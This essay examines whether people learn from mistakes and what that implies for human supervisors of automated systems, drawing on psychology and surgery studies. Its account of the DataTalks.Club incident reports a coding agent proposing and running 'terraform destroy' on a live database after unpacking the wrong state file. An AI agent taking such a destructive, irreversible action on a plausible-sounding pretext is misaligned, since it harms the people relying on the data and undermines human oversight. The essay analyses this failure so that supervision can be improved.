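# Whether people learn from mistakes, and what that means for human oversight of automated systems

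## What a human supervisor is expected to do and to learn

Many automated systems have a human supervisor whose job is to catch their failures. The supervisor monitors the system or reviews its output, and can correct, stop or override it. For example, a pilot watches the autopilot, and a radiologist checks what image-reading software has marked on a scan. Engineers and lawmakers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must approve a system's decisions or can intervene in them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

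People who rely on a supervisor often assume that the supervisor gets better with practice. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote that supervision consists of planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The last of these is in doubt. A common complaint is that people keep making the same mistakes, and if that is true of supervisors, a human check will let through as many failures after ten years as it did at the start.

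### A programmer and a coding agent

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He had most of the work done by Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on its user's computer as well as suggest them. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, gives the timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

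The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from that of his course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the agent then drew up a plan to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He stopped it after it had created some of them. He had switched to a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and had begun to build all of it again.

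Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them, and went to fetch the state file from the old machine. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder. Terraform's record now described the live course platform, and Grigorev did not notice the change. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the record, instead of deleting things one at a time. That sounded sensible to him, and he let the agent run it. He found out what had happened when the course website would not load. The command had deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with its automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

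Gaube and colleagues divide a supervisor's work into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring requires having relevant information, being able to notice it, and interpreting it correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness, and an action that is still feasible. Grigorev met most of these requirements. He teaches Terraform, and he had already halted the agent once that evening. But he missed the swap of the state file, so he misread the proposal to destroy.

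He was also in the loop only in the weaker sense. He had switched off the agent's requests for permission, so it did not have to wait for his approval, although he could still interrupt it. Leaving the requests on might not have helped, since he saw the fatal command and agreed with it. Frequent requests also lead people to stop looking closely at what they approve, a pattern that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

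Large companies rely on the same kind of check. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted code change by a junior or mid-level colleague after a run of outages. Amazon's spokesperson disputed the background in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026), writing that only one outage was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code. The rule makes sense only if senior engineers catch a good share of the errors.

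### How supervisors miss failures

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. For example, a plant operator who has watched a cooling system hold its temperature for months may check the gauges once an hour when the job calls for every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

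A related problem is automation bias, in which a person uses the system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives the example of hospital staff who rely on software to warn them of an excessive dose and do not respond to the danger when no warning comes. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, as Grigorev did with the destroy command.

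The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a starker case of commission among radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures do not directly apply to any real product. Experience of reading mammograms helped a good deal, but this is little evidence about whether radiologists do better after the software has misled them once.

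A natural way to compare supervisors is by their catch rate, the share of a system's failures that they detect and correct. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, gives figures from which a rough catch rate can be calculated. Her group had 80 students do a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, so they noticed about 59%. Students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, and noticed 97%. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Their catch rate for wrong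 instructions was therefore at most 35%.

The students with the aid still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A system can be well worth having even if its supervisor catches few of its errors, because the supervisor's misses matter only when the system is wrong.

Skitka could compute her figures because she had planted the failures herself. In ordinary work nobody knows how many failures there were, because some may have gone unnoticed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code review, gives human reviewers a catch rate of 50%. That figure results from giving equal weight in the data set to bugs that reviewers found before the code was merged and bugs that came to light afterwards, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers are. The benchmark does measure how much they leave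 for others to find, and the AI model claude-opus-5 detected 64% of the bugs that had got past them.

Silent failures, which are wrong outputs that trigger no alarm, failed test or other outward sign, are the hardest to count. The swapped state file was one, and AI-written code may contain many. Company leaders rate such code as cleaner than their own engineers' work, yet it breaks more often once real users arrive, according to a New Relic survey summarised in Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because a reviewer reading the source code won't see a fault that appears only under heavy load or in a rare combination of events.

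### The system's mistake and the supervisor's mistake

Grigorev lost his database through two mistakes. The agent put the record of a live system into a folder whose contents it was about to use for a mass deletion, and Grigorev let the deletion go ahead. He can learn from this that the agent can act on a file without finding out what the file describes, even while giving a reasonable-sounding justification, and that he was checking a command by judging the reason that came with it.

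A system and its supervisor can each make a mistake without the other making one. Grigorev did his job when he stopped the agent from building a hundred resources, which was the system's mistake. He made his own mistake when he overruled the system's correct advice to keep his projects separate. The hundred resources did little harm, and they were also a warning that Terraform's record could not be trusted that night. Within about an hour he was trusting it again. This looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, but the system's mistake was a reason for him to change his own habit.

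A supervisor who learns only half of the lesson can be no better off. One who learns only "this system fails" may start to distrust it everywhere, including on the tasks it does well, while one who learns only "I should have been more careful" may concentrate harder next time and still look in the wrong place. Grigorev told Rootly that the agent was not at fault, and that he would never have unpacked that file and then run destroy if he had been working by hand.

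### Three things the complaint can mean

A person learns from a mistake when making it leads them to do better on the same kind of task later. Remembering or regretting the mistake does not count as learning. Even under this definition, "people do not learn from their mistakes" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

Taken literally, the claim that people don't learn from mistakes means that they learn nothing from them. To support it, researchers would have to tell people about their errors, give them another try at the same kind of task, and find that they do no better than people who weren't told about theirs. The comparison group is essential because people improve with practice anyway, and someone who has just done unusually badly will tend to do better next time by chance alone. The people in the study must also have found out about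 their errors. If supervisors never hear of the failures they missed, we can't judge their ability to learn from the fact that they catch no more failures than before.

A milder claim is that people learn less from failure than from success. Testing it requires giving two groups equally informative feedback, one through wrong answers and the other through right ones, and then giving both the same test. A lower score in the failure group would support the claim, but it would not show that people learned little from failure or whether they would repeat the error.

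The complaint that people never learn may instead mean that they learn too little to stop the error from coming back. Testing this requires records long enough to show whether performance improves after an error and then levels off below what the task needs, or slips back. Suppose a supervisor's system fails 40 times a year, and the share of failures the supervisor catches rises from 60% to 75%. The supervisor has learned, because missed failures fall from 16 a year to 10. But an observer who sees only those 10 may well conclude that people never learn, and the improvement is little comfort to anyone harmed by one of them.

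Grigorev's story fits this last version best, though it is only one case. He made a long list of changes after the deletion, then told Rootly he thought he still had one problem, overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

### From a failure to a better check

For a failure to make a supervisor better at catching the next one, five things have to happen in order:

1. The system fails.
2. The supervisor finds out.
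3. The supervisor identifies the cause.
4. The supervisor changes how they check.
5. The supervisor keeps the change until the next failure.

If any step in this chain goes wrong, performance stays the same, even in a person who learns very well. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the failure goes right 80% of the time. The chance that all four go right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Most failures would then change nothing, and the person would look like a poor learner despite doing well at each step.

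Learning from a mistake requires a failure, so a reliable system gives its supervisor few chances to learn. The supervisor also has to find out about the failure. Grigorev found out quickly, because a website that people use had stopped working. This was harder for Skitka's students, because if they missed a gauge in the red zone, it returned to a safe value after ten seconds and the display showed no sign of the problem. A programmer who approves faulty code may be in a similar position, because the fault appears later, when people are using the software, and a different engineer may well fix it.

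Finding the cause of an accident is hard because there are usually several. Fortune (2026) attributed the lost database to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. In his alexeyondata post, Grigorev blamed his over-reliance on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. In the interview, he added that he had told the agent about the archive before checking that the cleanup was finished, and that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach the live system at all. These explanations are all true, but they call for different remedies. Someone who considered only the laptop mistake would move the state file to shared storage and keep approving the agent's commands as before.

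Grigorev did move the state file. He also took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands, and resolved to read every plan and carry out every destructive action himself. Those measures change how he checks. Several others, such as a setting that blocks deletion of the database and a second set of backups stored elsewhere, limit the damage when his checking fails.

The difference matters most at the last step. A deletion block stays on until someone turns it off, but reading every plan takes time every day. Nearly all of the plans will be fine, and the hours the agent saves are as tempting as they were before the accident. Grigorev has said he does not want to go back to working without such tools. His new habit of reading every plan has to last until the next bad one, which could be years away.

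## How much people learn from their own mistakes

The psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach built a game to measure how much people learn from their mistakes. They reported five studies with 1,674 participants in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). Participants consistently learned less from hearing that an answer was wrong than from hearing that it was right.

### The Facing Failure game

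Every question in the game has two possible answers. In the version that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe in *You Think Failure is Hard?*, players see two symbols from an ancient script and guess which one represents an animal. They then learn whether they guessed right. In the test that follows, they see the same two symbols and earn a bonus if they pick the one that represents a non-living, stationary object.

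A wrong guess is as informative here as a right one, because either verdict lets the player work out the answer to the test question with certainty. If a player picks symbol A as the animal and is right, B must be the object. If the player is wrong, B is the animal and A is the object. In this version the researchers also decide at random who hears which verdict, so players who hear "incorrect" are no less able than the others.

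Over 300 American telemarketers played a version about customer service. One question was whether poor service costs US companies about $90 billion or about $60 billion a year. After wrong guesses, the telemarketers' test scores were statistically indistinguishable from 50%, the score expected from guessing again. Players still learned less from failure when they could earn a bonus ten times their payment for taking part.

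Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention after failure because it hurts their self-esteem. In one of their studies, players who were told they were wrong remembered fewer of their own answers a few minutes later than players who got no feedback. In another, half of the participants watched someone else play, and they learned as much from that person's wrong guesses as from the right ones. Players also reported lower self-esteem after failure than after success, which statistically accounted for some of the difference in learning.

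### An objection, and some replications

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a problem with the test question about the symbols. A player who picked A as the animal and then ignored the feedback would probably pick B as the object, to be consistent. That answer is correct if the first guess was right and incorrect if it was wrong, so a player who learns nothing can appear to learn well from success and poorly from failure.

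Some made-up numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose players take in 40% of the feedback, whether it is good or bad news, and stay consistent with their first guess on three-quarters of the remaining questions. They would score 85% after success (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75) and 55% after failure (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25). The second score is close to chance, even though the players learned equally in both cases.

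In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accepted that consistency explains the results of some versions of the task, but argued that it does not explain those of the original version. The memory result supports their argument, since remembering one's own answers does not depend on how the test question is worded. The study of people watching others supports it less, because a spectator has no first guess to be consistent with, and so both explanations predict that spectators will learn equally from right and wrong guesses.

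Other researchers have repeated the experiment and got the same basic result. *Learning from failure* reports six preregistered experiments (the researchers set down their plans in advance) with 1,306 participants. Three varied whether the feedback was about "your answer" or "the answer", and a fourth varied whether players expected the task to be easy or hard. Failure feedback was worse for learning in all four, but the researchers found limits to the effect when they used a task with an underlying rule and brief instruction.

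*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) reports further limits from two preregistered experiments with 520 participants. The disadvantage of failure shrank when the researchers framed the stakes as a loss to avoid, and also when they gave people corrective feedback. They suggest that people in many applied settings may not be able to tune out. This depends on the setting, since a pilot whose autopilot has put the aircraft into a descent has to attend to it, but a programmer who gets an email about a bug in code approved last month can ignore it.

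Unlike most supervision, the game also has only two possible answers. If there were four, a player who reasoned perfectly after a wrong guess would still have three to choose from. A programmer who hears that a change broke the website may have dozens of possible causes to consider. But Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach note that failure can teach more than success when failure is rare. An engineer who has approved 200 good changes could learn far more from the first bad one than from another good one.

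### Why failure is hard to learn from

*Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026), a later summary of this research, distinguishes an emotional barrier to learning from a cognitive one. The emotional barrier is that failure is unpleasant, so people avoid hearing about it and stop paying attention to it once they have heard. For example, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach cite a study in which over 10% of people who took an HIV test never came back for the result.

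The cognitive barrier is that learning from failure takes more thought than learning from success. People can repeat what worked after a success, but after a failure they have to work out what went wrong and what would have been right, usually when they had not expected to fail.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach isolated this barrier with a game in which players choose one of three boxes, which contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 1 cent. Before choosing, players can find out where either the 20 cents or the loss is. A player who knows where the loss is can pick one of the other two boxes and win 50 cents on average. A player who knows where the 20 cents is does best to pick one of the other two boxes, but wins only about 40 cents on average. Yet roughly a third of players asked for the location of the 20 cents. They apparently did not see that knowing what to avoid was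 worth more. Hurt feelings can't explain their choice, since they had not yet failed at anything.

Both barriers are present in the Facing Failure game, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In one variant, players who had guessed wrong saw a message explaining that there were only two answers, so the other one had to be right. They learned more than players who did not see it, which suggests that some players had not made this inference themselves. But the message began with "TAKE NOTE", so it may also have helped players who had stopped paying attention to focus again.

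People can overcome the cognitive barrier by asking how things might have gone better. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe an experiment in which people worked on anagrams, and those prompted to think about how they could have done better improved on the next round. Few people do this unprompted. In another study, only 18% of college students had such thoughts when they considered how satisfied they were with a task they had just finished.

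Thinking about what might have been can also teach the wrong lesson. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, but people who thought about how they could have avoided their losses became less likely to discover this. One likely reason is that a contestant who switches and loses had first picked the winning door, and so regrets switching even though it was the right decision. Supervisors face the same difficulty whenever they check well and the result is still bad.

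### Experts and bad news

Experienced people seem to tolerate negative feedback better than beginners. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach summarise several studies by Finkelstein and Fishbach. In one, students in a beginners' French class looked for an instructor inclined to give positive feedback. In another, after students received negative feedback on their recycling habits, members of an environmental club became more likely to donate to environmental causes, while the average student became less likely to. The proposed explanation is that beginners take criticism as a sign that they should give up, whereas people who are already committed take it as a sign that they need to do more.

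This is encouraging, because many supervisors have years of experience and may want to know what they missed. However, these studies measured which feedback people looked for and how motivated they were afterwards, not whether they made fewer errors. The telemarketers also had experience, and the game asked about customer service, but they still scored at chance after their wrong guesses.

### Mistakes compared with being shown the answer

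A supervisor can't choose to have only successes, so it is useful to compare making a mistake with reading the right answer, as well as with succeeding. Fishbach reports that people who try to answer a question before seeing the answer learn more than people who see the question and answer together. She cites experiments by Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) and by Potts and Shanks (2014). Her explanation is that people pay more attention to an answer if they have first wondered what it is.

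In a classroom study, Metcalfe and colleagues (2025) taught students to engage actively with their errors, and these students did better on a state algebra exam than a control group. Fishbach concludes that, overall, people learn most from trying and succeeding, less from trying and failing, and least from instruction alone. By learning she means only improved performance on the task.

People who are confident in a wrong answer are more likely, once corrected, to get it right next time than people who were only guessing. Psychologists call this hypercorrection, and Janet Metcalfe discusses it in her review *Learning from Errors* (2017). Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is surprised to hear that it is Canberra, and the surprise makes the correction memorable. A supervisor who confidently approves a bad output should therefore be in a good position to learn from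 it, provided that somebody soon tells them about the mistake and what the right decision was.

### Mistakes that come back

Corrections can fade, however. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) asked people general-knowledge questions, corrected their errors, and tested some of them again a week later. Confident errors were still more likely than hesitant ones to stay corrected. But when people had forgotten the correct answer, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident in it. A supervisor who sees a certain kind of failure once a year would have to remember the correction for much longer than a week.

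Making an error can even increase the chance of repeating it. Warriner and Humphreys (2008) gave people definitions and asked for the matching words. When someone had a word on the tip of the tongue but couldn't produce it, the researchers let them struggle for either 10 or 30 seconds before showing them the answer. Two days later, people were more likely to get stuck again on the words they had struggled with for longer, apparently because they had been practising the error.

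The results may differ from those of the guessing experiments because of what people do before they see the answer. In the guessing experiments they make one attempt, while in the tip-of-the-tongue experiment they spend up to half a minute repeating a search that does not work. D'Angelo and Humphreys (2015) later found that people who managed to find the word themselves were less likely to get stuck on it again. Failing to retrieve a known word is quite unlike failing to notice a fault, so these results should not be applied directly to supervisors. They do show that seeing the right answer after an error does not always keep people from repeating it.

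### Feedback that makes people worse

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined research on feedback in general, covering 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so a typical person with feedback did better than about two thirds of people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance.

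Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain why so many feedback interventions did harm. Where the feedback directed people's attention mattered more. It worked better when it kept them thinking about the task, and worse when it made them think about themselves. Fishbach cites Kluger and DeNisi for a different conclusion, which is roughly that positive feedback reliably improves performance, while negative feedback often brings smaller gains, no gain or a decline.

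Researchers also disagree about whether praise teaches more than correction. *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback* notes that decades of research had suggested that feedback is more effective at correcting errors than at confirming right answers, which is the opposite of the Facing Failure result. Differences in what the feedback contains may explain part of the disagreement. A learner who is told only "incorrect" still has to work out the right answer, whereas a correction supplies it.

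### Heart surgeons after a patient's death

The mistakes in these experiments had only minor consequences for the people who made them. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino studied heart surgery, where failures can be fatal. They obtained records of all the minimally invasive bypass operations performed in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. In a bypass, the surgeon uses another blood vessel to route blood around a blocked heart artery. In the minimally invasive version, which was fairly new at the time, the heart keeps beating throughout.

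KC and colleagues studied 71 surgeons and 6,570 operations, of which 6,516 had complete records. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened about 3% of the time. They estimated how a patient's odds of dying depended on the surgeon's earlier successes and failures, and on those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

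Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds of death for later patients, and each earlier survival with about 0.7% lower odds. Each death among colleagues' patients was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, though this estimate is less certain. The surgeons seemed to learn from other people's failures and to do worse after their own, much like the players in the Facing Failure game.

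Surgeons still improved with practice overall. A surgeon who does 100 operations at a death rate of 3% has 97 survivals and 3 deaths. The statistical model adds their effects on a logarithmic scale, giving 97 × (−0.00727) + 3 × 0.1709, or about −0.19, so the odds of death fall by about a sixth. KC and colleagues also found a modest improvement when they estimated the effect of total experience directly.

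Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, found a different result with more data. They followed 307 surgeons who did bypass operations at 133 hospitals in California between 2003 and 2018. An earlier version of the study, in Park's (2023) *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, covered 177,574 operations and 4,216 deaths. As more of a surgeon's patients died, the survival rate of later patients, adjusted for how ill they were, first rose and then fell. Lee and Park argue that each death gives a surgeon more to learn from, but that repeated deaths wear down the motivation to learn.

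In Park's model, the log odds of survival rise by 0.245 for each accumulated death and fall by 0.005 times the square of the number of deaths. The odds therefore peak at 0.245 / (2 × 0.005), or about 25 deaths, though rounding means the peak could be anywhere from 22 to 27. Park reduced the weight of older deaths in this total by a tenth in each period. The average total was only 4.6 and the highest was 37. Very few surgeons can have reached the point at which learning is supposed to stop, so the study found improvement for most of them.

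### A problem with counting successes and failures

Studies like these can find learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed this in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* by generating 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. When they used the numbers of past successes and failures together to predict the next outcome, past failures still appeared to make success more likely.

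The reason is clear if we cut the sequence after each failure. Every piece except perhaps the last is then a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within a piece, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises, so the failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest. This makes successes appear to cause failure. But successes accumulate over the whole sequence while the failure rate stays at 1%, so the model has to offset their apparent effect by making past failures look beneficial.

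Bennett and Snyder list the Massachusetts study among those that use this method. The method's error makes failures look helpful, but KC and colleagues found them harmful, so the error alone can't have produced their result. The method also produces statistically significant findings too often, so it may have made the result look more certain than it was.

The California study is more vulnerable to the error, which could produce the kind of improvement that Lee and Park found. Park knew of the problem and tried to avoid it by counting a surgeon's total operations at all hospitals instead of successes at the hospital in question. For a surgeon who works at only one hospital, however, that total is almost the same as successes plus failures. Her results also show the same odd pattern as Bennett and Snyder's random data, in which failures appear to help and experience appears to harm. Once she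 included past deaths in the model, having done more operations appeared to make patients less likely to survive. Park reports that her findings held up in several alternative analyses, but some of the improvement may not be real.

To avoid the error, Bennett and Snyder recommend looking at a limited number of recent operations and counting only failures. They did this for more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. The usual risk of dying within a day of the operation was just over 1%. If a patient died that soon, the risk for the next patient at the same centre was about 0.8 percentage points higher. Deaths further back made no clear difference. The data do not identify the surgeon, so different surgeons may have performed the two operations.

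### Attribution, motivation or sicker patients

KC and colleagues explain their result by attribution, the causes people assign to events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck has no reason to change anything. This explanation fits the finding that surgeons benefited from their colleagues' failures, but the researchers had no information about what the surgeons thought.

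Lee and Park's motivational explanation has more evidence behind it, although they did not measure motivation either. Park found that surgeons kept learning from the deaths of colleagues' patients however many there were, as one would expect if it is their own failures that discourage them. Seniority does not explain the decline, which also appeared among surgeons with five years' experience or less. Surgeons with elite training, a professional fellowship or a focus on patient care reached the turning point later. In interviews, some surgeons described both getting discouraged and making excuses. One, recalling a patient who bled badly after an operation, said "my ego made me look at all the other possible options".

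A simpler possibility is that some surgeons start taking on sicker patients. They would then have more deaths both before and after any given date, and the earlier deaths would seem to have made them worse. KC and colleagues found evidence against this, because a surgeon's past failures were not linked to the recorded risk of their patients, but they could not rule out risks missing from the records. Park likewise found no sign that hospitals gave surgeons fewer or easier operations after poor results, but she too had to rely on recorded risk.

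The two studies remain hard to reconcile. Park suggests that earlier researchers may have disagreed because their surgeons had very few failures or very many. But the Massachusetts surgeons had about three deaths each on average, so according to her curve they should have been improving. Timing may be a better explanation. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2019), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, studied 4,306 heart operations at a large European hospital. They found that surgeons' performance got worse shortly after a death but improved in the long term, with shorter hospital stays for their patients. The short-term harm was smaller in teams whose members knew each other well. The liver transplants show a similar setback right after a death, but no later improvement.

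Deaths are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, because some patients die even though the surgeon did everything right, and others survive an error. If surgeons had nothing to learn about technique from many of the deaths in these studies, they could be learning well from their actual mistakes without the figures clearly showing it.

### Which version of the complaint survives

People learn at least something from their mistakes. Those who guess wrong and then see the answer learn more than those who only read it, and feedback improves performance on average.

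The claim that people learn less from failure than from success has better support. It holds in the Facing Failure game and in most of the replications, though some of the gap may come from the way the test works, and the gap shrinks when people get proper corrections. The results for the Massachusetts surgeons also fit the claim, if their patients' hidden risks did not change.

The evidence best supports the claim that people often learn too little from a mistake to avoid repeating it. Someone can correct a mistake they were confident about, then make it again once they forget the correction. A surgeon can improve over a career but do worse in the weeks after a patient's death. None of these studies followed supervisors of automated systems, and most of the people in them found out when they had failed, which supervisors often don't.

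## Why supervising automation gives few chances to learn

How much people learn from experience depends partly on the setting. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of a kind environment, the work of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and finds out within a day or so whether it rained.

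In a wicked environment, experience can make people confident in something false. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein retell an example from Hogarth in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, but each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

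In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the Amazon engineer Brooker (2019) applies the idea to engineering and quotes a later version of it, in which an environment is kind if the setting where people pick up information closely matches the setting where they use it. A supervisor picks up most information while the system is working, and has to use it when the system fails.

### What it takes to become an expert

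Kahneman is known for showing how often confident professionals are wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements are remarkably good. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is about to happen, and people must have a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

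Some nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

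For supervisors of automated systems, the first condition holds some of the time. Grigorev expected his coding agent to create five or six resources, so its plan to create a hundred was a valid cue, and he acted on it. Other cues can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style or citations as a sign that its answer was accurate. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of a program). People adopt these shortcuts because they usually work. The cues can also change when the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, so a supervisor may have to learn some of them again.

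Supervising automation is even harder to learn when errors are rare. Kahneman and Klein class predicting which loans will default as a low-validity task because defaults are uncommon, and they would give it to an algorithm. They also think that people must keep supervising such algorithms to monitor their performance and check whether conditions have changed. But the supervisor would be looking for the algorithm's errors, which are also rare, and so would struggle to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise.

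The second condition is even harder to meet, because a missed failure often produces no feedback. Supervisors may not notice that they lack skill at catching failures, because they are usually expert in something closely related. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging hard figures such as the money customers owe, but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer can be excellent at writing code and at finding the bugs that human colleagues tend to make, but have little skill at finding the ones an AI model makes.

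People's confidence is a poor guide to which of these skills they have. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he knew each of them well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Why confidence survives without skill

Hogarth and his colleague Hillel Einhorn had already explained how such confidence can last. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), they modelled confidence as something people learn from the frequency and importance of the good and bad outcomes they see. But people often get selective feedback, meaning they see the outcomes of some decisions and not others. A manager finds out how the applicants she hired turned out, but not how the ones she rejected would have done.

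Suppose 80% of applicants could do the job well, but the manager can't tell which ones. Her choices are no better than random, yet 80% of the people she hires will succeed. She sees four successes for every failure and concludes that she is a good judge of people. She could discover her mistake only by learning how the rejected applicants would have done, because 80% of them would have succeeded too.

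A supervisor of a reliable system can fall into the same error more easily. If one output in 5,000 is seriously wrong, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.98% of the time. Someone who reads carefully and stops half the bad outputs will be right in about 99.99% of their approvals. The careful reader lets through half as many failures, but the two will have almost the same experience from day to day.

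Feedback also depends on what the supervisor decides. If a supervisor flags an output as faulty, somebody usually investigates and finds out whether the supervisor was right. If the supervisor approves it, nobody checks it again unless something breaks. This makes false alarms more likely to be discovered than misses, which tend to go unnoticed.

### Experiments with selective feedback

Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, tested how much limited feedback hampers learning. Participants made hundreds of yes-or-no decisions from several cues, as an employer does when hiring. One group learned the outcome after every decision (full feedback), another learned it only after saying yes (conditional feedback), and a third received partial feedback. The researchers also set the base rate, the share of cases for which yes was the right answer,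 at 20%, 50% or 80%.

People with full feedback did best, but after 300 trials their advantage was small. At base rates of 50% and 80%, people with conditional feedback said yes less often than those with full feedback, and this caution persisted. At 20%, they ended up saying yes about as often as the full-feedback group but took longer to get there. People with partial feedback also learned more slowly, and still seemed to be learning after 500 trials.

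Elwin and colleagues proposed that people who get no feedback on a decision fill in the outcome they expected and remember it much as if it had happened. Under this idea, called constructivist encoding, an employer who rejects an applicant assumes that the person would have been a bad hire and counts the rejection as a success. A supervisor who thinks this way would count every approval that drew no complaint as correct. Stewart and colleagues found partial support for the idea, and their simulations suggested that their participants may have been overconfident about the decisions on which they got no feedback.

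These results are milder than one might expect from Einhorn and Hogarth's argument. Selective feedback slowed people down and sometimes biased them, but they still learned. However, few supervisors encounter failures as often as these participants encountered cases where the correct answer was yes. The participants had hundreds of trials in a short time, and even at the lowest base rate, yes was correct in about 60 of the first 300 cases.

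### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, a supervisor reviews 40 outputs a day, 220 days a year, and one output in 5,000 is seriously wrong. The supervisor reviews 8,800 outputs a year and can expect to see 8,800 / 5,000 = 1.76 serious failures. The chance of seeing none in a given year is (4,999/5,000)^8,800, or about 17%. At this rate, the supervisor would need about 34 years to see 60 failures, the number of positive cases that Stewart's participants saw in their first 300 trials.

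Now suppose that the supervisor catches half of the failures and hears about only one in five of the misses. The supervisor catches 0.88 failures a year and misses 0.88, but hears about 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176 misses a year, or one every 5.7 years. Since the supervisor knows about every catch, the apparent catch rate is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.176), or 83%.

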